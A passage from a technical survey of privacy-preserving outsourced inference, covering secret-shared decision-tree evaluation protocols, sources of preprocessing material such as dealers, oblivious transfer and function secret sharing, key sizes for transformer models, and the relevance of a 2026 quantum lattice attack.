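*Efficient and Private Scoring of Decision Trees, Support Vector Machines* (De Cock, Dowsley and colleagues, 2016) seems to offer a better starting point, because its secrecy doesn't depend on a mathematical problem being hard to solve. It builds tree evaluation from three sub-protocols, which select inputs obliviously, compare numbers and evaluate polynomials. But the parties have to supply the tree and the input as separate bits from the start. This simplifies comparisons, since the servers already hold shares of each number's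 bits and don't have to extract a carry, but everything else takes more work. For example, to select one 64-bit measurement, the servers have to select 64 bits. Zheng and colleagues call the protocol "not directly adaptable for efficient secure outsourcing", which is an objection to its efficiency.

They are more cautious about the other client–server tree protocols, saying that effective adaptation "remains largely unclear" but not that it is impossible. They give two reasons: the servers have to work on a hidden tree from the first step, and many of the protocols use garbled circuits or homomorphic encryption while the client is waiting. Only the hidden tree is specific to outsourcing, since the slow cryptography is also a drawback in the client–server setting.

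### From a binary matrix to a shared index

A tree of depth 2 is large enough to show how the outsourced protocols work. The patient's weight is 3, height 7, heart rate 2 and blood pressure 5, on a toy scale that fits arithmetic modulo 16. The root, node 1, tests whether blood pressure is below 7. Its left child, node 2, tests whether heart rate is below 4, and its right child, node 3, tests whether weight is below 2.

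In the 2020 protocol by Zheng's group, the provider describes these choices with a binary matrix. It has one row for each of the $J$ decision nodes and one column for each of the $I$ input values. Each row contains a single 1, in the column of the value that the node tests. Multiplying the matrix by the patient's input gives the selected values:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0&1\\0&0&1&0\\1&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}3\\7\\2\\5\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}5\\2\\3\end{pmatrix}.$$

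The provider shares every entry, and the servers multiply the matrix by the input as they would for a neural-network layer with secret weights.

The drawback is the size of the matrix. A full tree of depth 17 has 131,071 decision nodes, so with 57 input values the provider has to split about 7.5 million entries into shares, nearly all of them zeros. A provider with several trees has to do this for each one.

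In 2021, Zheng and colleagues replaced the matrix with a vector of $J$ indices, which is $(3, 2, 0)$ for the small tree. This reduces the provider's work from $O(J \cdot I)$ to $O(J)$. For each decision node, the provider now shares an index, a threshold and roughly one leaf prediction, or about three numbers instead of 59. This reduction of close to 20 times is consistent with the group's report that the provider's traffic fell by a factor of up to 19.

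The servers now need to use a shared index. Zheng and colleagues treat the patient's input as an array and read one entry obliviously, with a method adapted from a system for allocating radio spectrum. Suppose the index is 3, which is the entry for blood pressure. Server 0 holds the input shares 14, 4, 10 and 12 and the index share 12. Server 1 holds the input shares 5, 3, 8 and 9 and the index share 7.

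1. Server 1 adds a random mask, say 4, to each of its entries and rotates the array by a random shift, say 6. In an array of four, that is the same as a shift of 2, so the result is 12, 13, 9, 7.
2. Server 0 adds a random 5 to its index share and sends the result, $12 + 5 = 17$, or 1. Server 1 adds its own index share and its shift and returns $1 + 7 + 6 = 14$. Server 0 subtracts the 5 and gets 9, the index plus the shift.
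3. Position 9 is position 1 in an array of four. Server 0 fetches that entry by oblivious transfer and gets 13, which is server 1's share of the blood pressure plus the mask.
4. The servers swap roles. With a mask of 10 and a shift of 11 chosen by server 0, server 1 fetches position 14, or 2, and gets $12 + 10 = 22$, or 6.
5. Server 1 picks a random 7 as its new share and sends server 0 the number $6 - 4 - 7 = -5$, or 11. Server 0 adds the 13 it fetched and removes its own mask, which gives $11 + 13 - 10 = 14$.

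The new shares, 14 and 7, add up to 21, which is 5 modulo 16. Oblivious transfer stops each server from seeing which entry the other took, and the random shift hides which measurement that entry belongs to. The servers need new shifts for every node, because reusing one would send two nodes that test the same measurement to the same position.

The index vector moves work from the provider to the servers, and Zheng and colleagues accept this because their priority is to reduce the load on the provider and the client. For a model that rarely changes, the older matrix could need less traffic between the servers, because they could open a masked copy of it once and keep it, as with a fixed weight matrix. Apart from new preprocessing material, each server would then send only 57 masked input values, or 456 bytes, per query. In the array read, each server has to send 57 masked entries for each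 of the 131,071 nodes, or about 60 megabytes. The 2020 protocol probably doesn't reuse a masked matrix, since Ma and colleagues count $J \cdot I$ multiplication triples for its selection step.

### Comparing everywhere and multiplying along the paths

The servers now hold shares of each node's input value and threshold, and they compare the two by extracting a top bit. They do this for all nodes in the same seven rounds. In the small tree, blood pressure is below 7 and heart rate is below 4, so $v_1 = v_2 = 1$. Weight is not below 2, so $v_3 = 0$. The patient's path goes right at the root and never reaches node 2, but the servers must still do the comparison at that node because skipping it would show them which way the path went.

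To find the right leaf without revealing it, the servers give each left edge the value $1 - v_j$ and each right edge the value $v_j$. An edge therefore has the value 1 if the patient's input leads along it and 0 otherwise. For each leaf, the servers multiply the edge values on the path from the root:

$$g_1=(1-v_1)(1-v_2),\quad g_2=(1-v_1)v_2,\quad g_3=v_1(1-v_3),\quad g_4=v_1v_3.$$

Only the path to the correct leaf has no zero on it, so exactly one product is 1. If $u_z$ is the prediction at leaf $z$, the sum $\sum_z g_z u_z$ is the tree's answer. With the predictions 1, 4, 6 and 2 at the four leaves, the results are:

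| Leaf | Prediction | Path | Product of edge values | Number of wrong turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Left, left | $0 \cdot 0 = 0$ | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | Left, right | $0 \cdot 1 = 0$ | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | Right, left | $1 \cdot 1 = 1$ | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | Right, right | $1 \cdot 0 = 0$ | 1 |

The sum is 6, and the servers hold it only as shares.

If the servers work from the root downwards, each decision node below the root takes one multiplication. When $g$ is the product for the path to a node, the product for its right child is $gv$ and the product for its left child is $g - gv$, which the servers can compute without another message. At depth 17 this takes 16 rounds. The servers can instead multiply the 17 edge values of each path in pairs, then multiply the results in pairs, and so on. This takes five rounds but more multiplications, because the paths share fewer intermediate products.

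### Adding up path costs instead

The 2017 protocol by Tai and his co-authors finds the correct leaf by addition, as the last column of the table shows. Each left edge has the value $v_j$ and each right edge has the value $1 - v_j$, so each wrong turn adds 1 and only the correct leaf has a total of 0. Servers can add secret-shared numbers without exchanging messages, so this looks like a big improvement on multiplying.

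The servers can't look for the zero by opening the costs in leaf order, because they would see which leaf the patient reached. In the 2017 protocol, the client looks for it instead. The hospital multiplies each encrypted cost by a random number and adds another random multiple of the cost to the leaf's prediction. It then shuffles the leaves and sends the client the whole list. The client decrypts the costs, finds the zero and reads the prediction next to it. The other predictions remain randomly masked.

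The client therefore has to download something for every leaf. In a full tree of depth 17, each leaf has two numbers, and each number is split between the two servers as two eight-byte shares, so the client downloads 4.2 megabytes per query. With path products, the client downloads only the two shares of the answer, which total 16 bytes at any tree depth. Zheng and colleagues chose products for this reason.

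Path costs work much better in the setting they came from, where the hospital can read its own tree. The hospital doesn't need to pad the tree, so for a tree with 58 decision nodes the client receives a list of 59 leaves, which reveals the number of nodes. The 2017 protocol also masks the costs modulo a prime, which leaks less than masking them modulo $2^{64}$. There, an even cost stays even whatever random number multiplies it, so the client would learn a little about the paths it didn't take.

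### Why padding grows so fast

Both methods depend on which edges lead to which leaf, so the two servers need a public tree shape to follow. Zheng and colleagues make this shape a full tree, which reveals only the depth. Suppose the hospital's tree has a leaf at depth 5 and a total depth of 17. The provider replaces that leaf with a subtree of 4,095 dummy decision nodes and gives all of the subtree's leaves the original leaf's prediction. The patient then gets the right answer regardless of the results of the dummy comparisons.

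One extra level doubles the size of a full tree, even if the real tree gains only a single node. Real trees are often deep but sparse, as the trained examples in Ma and colleagues show:

| Training data | Depth | Real decision nodes | Nodes if each short path gets its own dummies | Nodes in a full tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 15 | 168 | 1,161 | 32,768 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 20 | 4,191 | 23,073 | 1,048,576 |
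| Diabetes | 28 | 393 | 6,432 | Over 200 million |
| Boston (house values) | 30 | 425 | 6,768 | Over a billion |

Another of their trees, for detecting spam, has 58 decision nodes, a depth of 17 and 57 input values. The largest tree that Zheng and colleagues tested has the same depth and number of input values. With full padding, the servers would make 131,071 comparisons, about 2,260 for each real node.

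The servers can't leave dummy nodes out of the computation, because a server that could recognise them would learn the shape of the tree. A protocol can avoid the work of processing dummy nodes only by never visiting them.

### Following one path blindfolded

Ma and three colleagues, who also wrote the 2017 protocol, do this in a protocol that starts out as client–server. The model owner sends the client an encrypted copy of the tree before the query, and the client can decrypt exactly one node on each level.

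The encryption uses two random keys per level, one for going left and one for going right. The key to a node is the XOR of the level keys along its path. For example, the node reached by going left and then right from the root opens only with the left key of the first level combined with the right key of the second. A client holding those two keys can't open any of the other three nodes on that level. For a tree with 17 levels of decisions, 34 random keys are enough to give every node its own key.

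Each node contains the client's shares of the threshold and of the index. The owner uses the same share for all nodes on a level, so it can take part in the next step without knowing which node the client has reached. Reusing a mask is normally unsafe, but here the client decrypts only one node per level and so sees only one number under each mask. At each level, the two parties do the following:

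1. The client decrypts the node and gets its shares of the threshold and the index.
2. It rotates its list of measurements by its index share and masks every entry. The owner fetches the entry at its own index share by oblivious transfer, so the two now hold shares of the right measurement.
3. A small garbled circuit compares the measurement with the threshold. The client receives either the left key or the right key for that level, and the owner learns nothing about the result.

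The client needs to know which encrypted node to open next, which would normally reveal whether the path goes left or right. To prevent this, the owner tosses a coin for each level of the tree to decide whether to swap all the left and right children at that level. The client sees only the direction after any swap.

With this method, a tree with 17 levels of decisions needs 17 comparisons instead of 131,071. But the parties need more rounds of communication, because they can't start one level until they have finished the level above. Ma and colleagues count $2d - 1$ rounds for depth $d$.

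Their version for sparse trees also removes most of the padding. It adds at most one dummy node per level, shared by all the short paths. When the client reaches a leaf early, it continues through the dummy nodes to the bottom, so every evaluation has the same length. Each node stores a number, which is the prediction at a real leaf and 0 everywhere else. The client adds up these numbers along its path to get the prediction without learning where on the path it was stored.

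Several paths now lead to the same dummy node, so a node's left-and-right position no longer determines where it is stored. Instead, the owner shuffles the nodes and stores in each one hidden pointers to its children. In this format, the Boston tree needs 879 encrypted entries, including leaves, compared with more than a billion nodes in a full tree. The client learns an upper limit on the number of decision nodes, which full padding would have hidden.

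### Extending the protocol to two clouds

Ma and colleagues also extended their protocol to two non-colluding clouds, which shows that at least some client–server tree protocols can be adapted. The simplest extension would give one cloud everything the client holds and the other everything the owner holds, then run the protocol as before. They explain that this is safe for only one query. Because the shares and random choices never change, a cloud that saw the same intermediate result in two queries would learn that the two patients had something in common.

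In the actual extension, the provider and the client each send ordinary additive shares to the two clouds and can then go offline. For every query, each cloud treats its share of the tree as a separate tree. It splits the share again, encrypts one part with new keys and sends it to the other cloud. The clouds then run two copies of the protocol in step, with opposite roles, much like the swapped version of Delphi's linear layer.

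The two copies can't run independently. Each contains only a share of the index, which is a random number, so a copy working alone would fetch a random measurement. The clouds therefore add the matching shares from both copies before each fetch and each comparison, so that the fetch uses the real index and the comparison uses the real threshold.

Several features of the original protocol made this possible. The owner reads its tree only while preparing the encrypted copy. That preparation consists mainly of subtracting random numbers, which works as well on a share of a threshold as on the threshold itself. The later selection and comparison steps take shares as input. In the 2017 protocol, by contrast, the owner has to look up indices and thresholds in the middle of the computation.

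Outsourcing also lets several hospitals each share their part of a patient's record with the clouds, which then evaluate one tree on the combined record. The client–server version can't easily do this. If the tree owner had to ask a particular hospital for a value, that hospital would learn that the tree tests it. Several tree owners can likewise contribute trees to a random forest, which combines the answers of many trees.

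The extension is less complete than the client–server protocol because Ma and colleagues describe it only for full trees. Each cloud therefore still has to encrypt an exponentially large tree for every query, although it can do this with fast operations before the query arrives. At depth 17, the online phase takes 34 rounds. A sparse version looks feasible because the clouds could split and encrypt the hidden pointers in the same way, but the pointers in both copies would also have to lead to the same real node.

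They criticise the 2020 protocol by Zheng's group for comparing at every node, as the protocols with few rounds do, while still taking many rounds. The 2021 version needs fewer rounds for the comparisons, but it still compares at every node.

### OnePath and its trusted helper

*OnePath* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also visits only the nodes on the patient's path. It uses two clouds and a key generation centre that all the other parties trust. The centre hands out the keys and has to stay online during every query.

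OnePath hides the index with a row of the binary matrix described above. The provider generates a pseudorandom row from a secret seed, adds it to the matrix row, and uploads the sum. The client receives the seed, calculates how much the pseudorandom row will distort the result at each node, and uploads shares of the corrections. The servers can then select the right measurement without exchanging messages.

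To compare a measurement $x$ with a threshold $\theta$, the provider picks a random whole number $b$ between 1 and 100 and encrypts the coefficients of a straight line:

$$R = 0.5 + b\,(x - \theta).$$

$R$ is above 0.5 exactly when $x$ is above the threshold. The servers calculate $R$ with functional encryption, in which a key lets its holder decrypt only one function of the encrypted data. Here the function is a weighted sum of the line's coefficients. The key centre makes a key for each server from that server's share of the measurement, and the two decrypted results add up to $R$.

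One server has to see $R$ to choose the next branch, so the servers take turns, with one learning the direction on odd levels and the other on even levels. Yuan and colleagues consider the path private as long as neither server knows all of it. This is a weaker goal than in the protocol by Zheng and colleagues, where neither server learns the result of any comparison.

The steps they describe seem to leak more than that:

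- Server 1 holds the whole encrypted tree. When server 2 has chosen a branch, it sends the chosen subtree back, and the protocol contains no step that encrypts the subtree again. Server 1 could compare it with its own copy and find out which way server 2 went.
- $R$ reveals more than a direction. If $R - 0.5$ is 7, then $b$ must be 1 or 7, so the measurement is either 7 or 1 above the threshold. The provider fixes $b$ when it uploads the tree, so results from different patients at the same node are also comparable.
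- Both servers send their shares of each selected measurement to the key centre, which could add them and read the value.
- The client's keys decrypt the predictions at all the leaves, and the seed removes the masks from the indices. As in designs that encrypt a model under each client's key, a cloud company that signed up as a client could therefore read both for the whole tree.

OnePath also requires padding because it assumes a full tree. Although the servers skip most of the nodes, the client has to prepare a correction for every one. At depth 17, the shares of these corrections total about 2.1 megabytes, more than two thousand times what the client uploads in the protocol by Zheng and colleagues.

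Yuan and colleagues write that earlier single-path protocols, including the one by Ma and colleagues, require the user to stay online. This is true of the client–server version, which is the one their comparison table describes, but not of the two-cloud extension.

| | Zheng and colleagues, 2021 | Ma and colleagues, two clouds | Yuan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes compared per query | All | One per level, in two linked copies | One per level |
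| Tree shape | Full | Full in the version they spell out | Full |
| What a server learns about the path | Nothing | Nothing | The direction on at least every other level |
| Extra party during the query | None | None | Trusted key centre |
| Client's upload | Shares of its input | Shares of its input | Shares of its input and a correction for every node |

### Kangaroo's shape

Kangaroo, by Xu and colleagues, belongs mainly to the client–server setting. It packs many tree nodes into one ciphertext, so a single encrypted operation works on all of them. The model owner selects the input values by multiplying the client's encrypted data by a plaintext binary vector.

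Its outsourced version has one cloud and a model owner who must stay online. The owner encrypts the model and the client encrypts its input, both under the owner's key. The cloud computes on the ciphertexts, while the owner decrypts masked intermediate values and helps with comparisons and paths through the tree. If the cloud passed the client's ciphertext to the owner, the owner could decrypt it, so the cloud and the owner must not collude, just as two clouds must not. Xu and colleagues mention that a version with two clouds is possible but don't develop one.

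Protocols for two clouds could still combine two ideas from earlier decision-tree protocols, path costs and path products. The parties add up the costs along each path, then use one round of secure comparisons to turn the zero into a 1 and every other cost into a 0. This gives the client a single answer without multiplying along the paths.

They also avoid full padding by having the owner add a limited number of dummy nodes, randomly swap left and right children, and publish the resulting shape. Path products work on any public shape, so two servers could evaluate such a tree as easily as a full one. The published shape would reveal an upper limit on the number of real nodes and some information about how the tree branches, though the owner could hide more by adding more dummies. For a tree like Boston's, with 425 real nodes and a depth of 30, the servers would make fewer than 5,000 comparisons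 instead of a billion, even with ten times as many dummies as real nodes.

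## How much of the work can be done before a query arrives, and who does it?

Two servers can make multiplication triples days before a patient sends a query, because a triple consists of random numbers that don't depend on the patient or the model. The number of triples a query needs depends only on public sizes, such as the depth of a tree or the number of neurons in a layer, so the servers can build up a stock at night and use it during the day.

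### What the online time leaves out

Preparing triples in advance shortens the patient's wait but doesn't reduce the total work. For the full tree of depth 17, the servers make 131,071 comparisons per query, and each takes 187 multiplications of single bits, for a total of 24.5 million bit triples. Converting the results to integers, multiplying along the paths and selecting the prediction takes another 393,000 triples of 64-bit numbers. Zheng and colleagues assume that all these triples are ready in advance, suggest that a semi-honest third party could supply them, and study only the online phase.

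Online time measures how long a patient waits, but it understates what the service costs to run because it leaves out the dealer's preparation. iDASH 2026, the privacy competition that Pentyala and colleagues won with their drug-binding system, also timed only the online phase. In their tests with batches of 512, the two servers needed about 10 milliseconds per prediction, while the dealer took 78 seconds to prepare each batch, or 152 milliseconds per prediction. Keeping the two servers busy all day would take about 15 such dealers. A hospital with 1,000 queries a day would need only two and a half minutes of one dealer's time, so leaving out preparation matters much more for a busy service.

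### A dealer, and what it could learn

A dealer is the simplest source of triples. It draws $a$ and $b$, computes $c = ab$, splits all three numbers into shares and sends them to the servers. It can reduce traffic by sending each server a short random seed from which to generate its shares. The dealer must still send one server's share of $c$ in full, because that share has to be chosen so that the two shares of $c$ combine to give $ab$. For the depth-17 tree, this reduces the delivery from 18.6 megabytes per server to 6.2 megabytes for one server and a few bytes for the other.

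The dealer never receives shares of the input or the model, so it learns nothing by itself, but it can learn everything if one server helps it. In the earlier multiplication of 5 by 3, the servers opened the numbers 14 and 9. The dealer knows that $a$ was 7 and $b$ was 10. If either server passes on the opened numbers, the dealer can compute $14 + 7 = 21$, which is 5 modulo 16, and $9 + 10 = 19$, which is 3. The same attack works on every multiplication, including those that involve the model's weights.

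Adding a dealer creates two new pairs of parties that must not collude. Pentyala and colleagues explicitly assume that their dealer produces correct random numbers and colludes with neither server.

A dealer that can listen to the link between the servers can recover queries without either server's help. The masked numbers the servers exchange look random to any other eavesdropper, but the dealer can remove the masks. The servers should therefore encrypt their link. The dealer should also delete its random numbers after delivering them, because an intruder who later copied the dealer's files and one server's records could otherwise recover old queries.

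### The client or the provider as dealer

A service can avoid hiring a third organisation by having the client, here a patient, make the triples. *SecureML* (Mohassel and Zhang, 2017) describes a client-aided version that does this. A patient has no reason to leak the masks that protect their own record, but the same triples also mask the model. The servers open $E = W - B$, and the patient knows $B$, so a patient who colludes with one server can read the weights. A cloud company that runs one of the servers could do this alone by signing up as a patient.

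The work would also raise the client's traffic for the depth-17 tree from 0.91 kilobytes to about 6 megabytes per query. In a neural network, the servers could no longer keep one masked copy of the model for all patients, because each patient would bring a different $B$.

If the provider makes the triples instead, the model is safe but the patient's data is at risk. The provider knows $A$, so it can recover the input if one server shares $X - A$ with it. This is a serious weakness because the provider usually chooses and pays both servers. The provider also has to stay online or upload a large stock of triples in advance.

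### Triples made by the two servers

The servers don't need a dealer if they compute the triples together. In the protocol by Li and colleagues, one server encrypts its shares of $a$ and $b$, and the other computes on the ciphertexts. The servers also compute while sending data, which makes generation 13.6% faster. A packed batch of 4,096 triples takes 17 milliseconds. At that rate, the 24.5 million bit triples for one query to the depth-17 tree would take about 100 seconds. Packing suits neural networks, which multiply large numbers, better than trees, where most products involve single bits.

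Oblivious transfer suits bits better. Suppose server 0 holds the bit $a_0$, server 1 holds the bit $b_1$, and they need shares of the cross term $a_0b_1$. Server 0 picks a random bit $r$ and offers two items, $r$ and $r \oplus a_0$. Server 1 takes the first if $b_1 = 0$ and the second if $b_1 = 1$. It now holds $r \oplus a_0b_1$, and server 0 keeps $r$. A second transfer in the opposite direction gives them shares of the other cross term.

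For longer numbers, the servers use one transfer for each bit of $b_1$. For bit $i$, server 0 offers $r_i$ and $r_i + 2^ia_0$. In the triple used earlier, $a_0$ was 2 and $b_1$ was 13, which is 1101 in binary. If the masks are 3, 9, 6 and 12, starting from the lowest bit, server 1 receives 5, 9, 14 and 12. These add up to 40, or 8 modulo 16. Server 0 keeps the negative of the sum of its masks, which is $-30$, or 2 modulo 16. The shares 8 and 2 add up to 10, which equals $2 \cdot 13$ modulo 16.

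The drawback of this method is traffic. Standard OT extension sends 128 bits per transfer in addition to the items themselves, so a bit triple takes 32 bytes and a 64-bit triple takes about 2.6 kilobytes. One query to the depth-17 tree would need about 1.8 gigabytes of preprocessing traffic, while the online multiplications that use up these triples need only about 25 megabytes.

Newer "silent" forms of oblivious transfer remove most of this traffic. The servers exchange a small amount of data once, and each expands it locally into millions of random transfers, at less than one bit of traffic per transfer. Bit triples then need almost no communication, because all their ingredients are random. The 64-bit triples still need about 520 bytes each to adjust the random transfers to the right multiples of $a_0$. For the same tree, the total falls to about 0.2 gigabytes, but the servers must do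 more computation.

### One comparison with function secret sharing

A comparison with the look-ahead adder takes seven rounds, even with triples. Function secret sharing reduces this to one by preparing the comparison itself in advance. For example, the root of the small tree from the previous section tests whether a blood pressure of 5 is below 7. The servers first subtract their shares locally, which gives them shares of $5 - 7 = -2$, or 14 modulo 16. They then need the top bit, which shows whether the difference is negative.

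1. Before the query, the dealer draws a random mask, say 11, and splits it into shares. In binary, 11 is 1011, so its top bit is 1 and its lower bits form the number 3. The dealer also splits the top bit into the bits 0 and 1, one for each server.
2. The dealer makes two keys for a function that equals 1 if a number is below 3 and 0 otherwise. It gives each server one key.
3. When the query arrives, the servers add the mask to the difference and open the sum. They see $14 + 11 = 25$, or 9. In binary, this is 1001, so the top bit is 1 and the lower bits form the number 1.
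4. Each server evaluates its key at 1, without exchanging any messages.
5. The servers combine the results to get shares of the top bit of the difference.

Without the mask, the servers would have to compare a secret number with zero. The mask moves this threshold to a random place, and the keys hide where it went. With $u$ for the difference, $r$ for the mask and $\hat u = u + r$ for the opened number, Pentyala and colleagues combine the parts as follows:

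$$\mathrm{top}(u) = \mathrm{top}(\hat u) \oplus \mathrm{top}(r) \oplus [\hat u_{\text{low}} < r_{\text{low}}].$$

The bracket is 1 if the comparison inside it is true. The formula is binary subtraction, in which subtracting $r$ from $\hat u$ requires a borrow from the top bit exactly when the lower bits of $\hat u$ are smaller than those of $r$. In the example, it gives $1 \oplus 1 \oplus 1 = 1$, so the difference is negative and 5 is less than 7.

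The simplest keys are tables of random-looking bits that add up to the function modulo 2:

| Number | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Server 0's key | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Server 1's key | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

At position 1, server 0 reads 1 and server 1 reads 0. Server 0 adds its share of the mask's top bit, 0, and the public top bit, 1, to the value it read, and gets 0 modulo 2. Server 1 adds only its share of the mask's top bit, 1, and gets 1. These results are shares of the answer, 1, which neither server knows.

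Such a table would have $2^{63}$ entries for 64-bit numbers. The actual keys replace it with a binary tree of pseudorandom values, with one leaf for every possible number. Each server gets a different random seed for the root and expands it down the path to the opened number. The dealer supplies a correction word for each level. The servers' values differ while this path follows the one to the hidden threshold. Once it branches off, the comparison is decided, and the correction words make the two servers' values identical, so everything the servers add after that cancels out.

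The dealer can make these keys without knowing the tree, because the threshold of 7 is already part of the shared difference. Activation functions often have fixed, public thresholds instead. For a public threshold $\beta$, the compiler in *FuseFSS* uses

$$[x < \beta] = [\hat x < \theta] \oplus [\hat x < r] \oplus w,$$

where $\theta = \beta + r$ modulo $2^\ell$, and $w$ is 1 if that addition wraps around. The servers hold $w$ only as shares, since it would reveal something about the mask.

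Collusion has the same effect here as with triples. A dealer that learns the opened 9 can subtract its mask of 11 and get $-2$. A server that obtained both keys could find the mask without the dealer's help.

### Fewer rounds, larger keys

To find the sign of a 64-bit number, each server sends 64 bits in one round, compared with 374 bits over seven rounds with the look-ahead adder. For a full ReLU, the traffic falls only by about half, because both methods still need two ordinary multiplications at the end.

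Pentyala and colleagues calculated that their whole network would need about 435,000 comparisons per prediction if the drug, the protein and the weights were all secret. This case is the closest to outsourced inference with a private model. With a ripple-carry adder, the comparisons would take 1,727 rounds and each server would send 481 megabytes. Function secret sharing would reduce this to 90 rounds and 41.5 megabytes per server. A look-ahead adder would narrow the gap in rounds.

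Each key contains a 128-bit correction word for each of 63 levels, which comes to more than a kilobyte. For 435,000 comparisons, each server therefore has to store at least 440 megabytes of keys, about as much as it saves in online traffic. If a dealer makes the keys, they still have to be sent over a network, but this happens before the patient starts waiting.

When only the drug is secret, as in the competition, the same network needs 12,624 comparisons, and the keys take up more than 10 megabytes per prediction on each server, or over a terabyte for 100,000 predictions. Each server loads the keys for one batch into its graphics processor, runs the batch and discards the keys. Evaluation also takes more computing than an adder, since each comparison runs the AES cipher repeatedly through 63 successive levels.

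### Making the keys in trusted hardware

Two servers could make the keys themselves, but with a general protocol they would have to run a cipher on secret values at every level of the tree. Otak instead generates the keys on trusted hardware, a protected processor in each cloud, and leaves everything else to ordinary machines. The servers make their triples with homomorphic secret sharing. For a matrix of 1,024 by 1,024 entries, Nawaz and colleagues report at least 7.6 times less network overhead than earlier methods.

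Nawaz and colleagues cite a system that runs the whole model inside one protected chip with less than 20% overhead, but anyone who defeats that chip gets the model and the patient's data. In Otak, the chips handle only random masks and keys and take no part in the online phase. They run under 1,300 lines of code, and the hardware-based systems that Nawaz and colleagues compare with Otak run at least 14 times as much. Less code leaves less room for bugs, but it doesn't protect against a manufacturer's back door or an attacker who measures the chip's power use.

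A single chip per server is still a dealer in effect, because a server operator who can read the chip learns the masks and can decode the opened numbers. The full design uses three chips per server, each from a different vendor. The three chips make the keys through a three-party protocol, so no single chip has them. The security definition covers an attacker who controls one server's ordinary machines and one vendor's chips in both clouds.

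For this, Nawaz and colleagues designed a three-party protocol specifically for the two kinds of function that their keys represent. It needs about 30 times less network traffic than a general three-party protocol. They ran their prototype across Amazon and Microsoft clouds and calculated that computing and network use cost 5.4 to 385 times less than in earlier two-server systems.

| Source of the random material | Who does the work | Who must be trusted, besides two servers that don't collude | What the source and one server could learn together |
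|---|---|---|---|
| Outside dealer | The dealer | The dealer | The model and the queries |
| Client | Every client, for its own queries | Every client | The model |
| Provider | The provider | The provider | The clients' inputs |
| Homomorphic encryption | Both servers | Nobody | No separate source |
| Oblivious transfer | Both servers | Nobody | No separate source |
| Otak's hardware | Chips make keys, servers make triples | At least two of the three chip vendors | Nothing with one vendor's chips; the masked values if the attacker learns the keys |

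### What language models need for each query

The keys can become large for the transformer networks behind language models. *FuseFSS* compares its compiler with Sigma, a 2024 system that also uses function secret sharing on graphics processors. Both ran on two RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell cards, one per server, and two EPYC 9654 processors. Among the models tested, those in the BERT family analyse text and the others generate it. A token is a word or part of a word. All results are for one query at a time.

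| Model | Tokens | Key generation, Sigma | Key generation, *FuseFSS* | Keys, Sigma | Keys, *FuseFSS* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 128 | 0.07 s | 0.06 s | 0.35 GB | 0.27 GB |
| BERT-base | 128 | 1.32 s | 1.08 s | 18.1 GB | 13.7 GB |
| BERT-large | 128 | 3.21 s | 2.48 s | 48.8 GB | 37.1 GB |
| GPT-2 | 128 | 1.20 s | 0.99 s | 15.3 GB | 11.9 GB |
| GPT-Neo | 128 | 5.42 s | 4.35 s | 81.8 GB | 65.7 GB |
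| LLaMA-7B | 64 | 6.38 s | 5.09 s | 146.1 GB | 134.2 GB |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 64 | 7.27 s | 6.58 s | 175.4 GB | 160.0 GB |

The servers can use each key only once, so storing keys for 1,000 queries takes a thousand times as much space as for one. With *FuseFSS*, the keys for 1,000 queries take 13.7 terabytes for BERT-base, 65.7 for GPT-Neo and 160 for LLaMA-3.1-8B, compared with 18.1, 81.8 and 175.4 terabytes with Sigma. Generating the keys for 1,000 BERT-base queries takes about 18 minutes with *FuseFSS*.

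A service with steady demand could keep a smaller stock of keys and replace them as it uses them. Delivery would then be the bottleneck, because the keys for one BERT-base query take about one second to generate but 34 seconds to send over a single link at 400 megabytes per second, the speed that *FuseFSS* assumes for a long-distance network. The paper's threat model assumes only a "conceptual dealer", so its projected network times leave out this delivery.

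*FuseFSS* reduces key size by combining the comparisons that an activation function needs. One pair of keys gives the results of all the comparisons, and another gives the coefficients for the section of the curve that contains the input. The keys for a single activation function become 5 to 6 times smaller. The keys for a whole BERT or GPT model shrink by 20% to 24%, and those for the two LLaMA models at 64 tokens shrink by only 8% to 9%.

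Adding a mask can push one section of the curve past the end of the number range, which splits it in two, so the size of a key could reveal something about the mask. *FuseFSS* therefore pads every set of keys to a fixed size. In one test, the padding increased the evaluation time of an activation function from 0.26 to 1.01 milliseconds.

These figures assume public weights. If the provider's weights are secret, the linear layers also need matrix triples, but these are small when the servers keep the same masked copy of the model. For a layer with 1,024 inputs and outputs, each new triple takes about 16 kilobytes per server per token, while comparison keys for 1,024 outputs take more than a megabyte.

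### What keeps the random material secret

Shares hide their numbers perfectly, but the methods for making triples usually provide weaker secrecy. A dealer could preserve perfect secrecy for multiplications by delivering truly random triples in full, for example on a disk. If it sends short seeds instead, secrecy depends on the pseudorandom generator. Function secret sharing also depends on a pseudorandom generator, because its keys are compressed tables.

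Without a dealer, security depends on problems that researchers believe are hard. Oblivious transfer needs some public-key cryptography to start, and common versions use elliptic-curve cryptography, which a large quantum computer could break. Silent versions also rely on the difficulty of solving noisy equations over bits. The homomorphic encryption that Li and colleagues use relies on the difficulty of problems about structured lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

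If the encryption is broken later, old queries could be exposed. In the protocol by Li and colleagues, one server receives the other's shares of $a$ and $b$ in encrypted form. If that server stores them and can decrypt them years later, it can add its own shares to get $a$ and $b$, then unmask the numbers that the servers opened. An outsider who recorded the same messages would still lack that server's own shares.

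### The November 2026 lattice results

In November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that attacks certain problems on structured lattices. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) deals mainly with encryption and signature standards and reaches no conclusion about homomorphic encryption. Its technical findings are still relevant because the algorithm applies to some versions of ring learning with errors, the problem of recovering a secret from noisy equations between polynomials. Learning with errors also underlies fully homomorphic encryption, as Smart notes in *Implications of the Proposed Quantum Attack on LWE*, an analysis of an earlier attack claim that its author has since withdrawn.

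The new algorithm's advantage grows with the degree $n$ of the polynomials. For lattices of a fixed rank, meaning a fixed number of structured components, it runs in about $n^{O(\log n)}$ time. The US standards keep $n$ at 256 and add components to increase security. Li and colleagues use a degree of 4,096, and homomorphic schemes generally need large degrees, so these schemes seem more exposed in theory to this kind of attack than the standards are.

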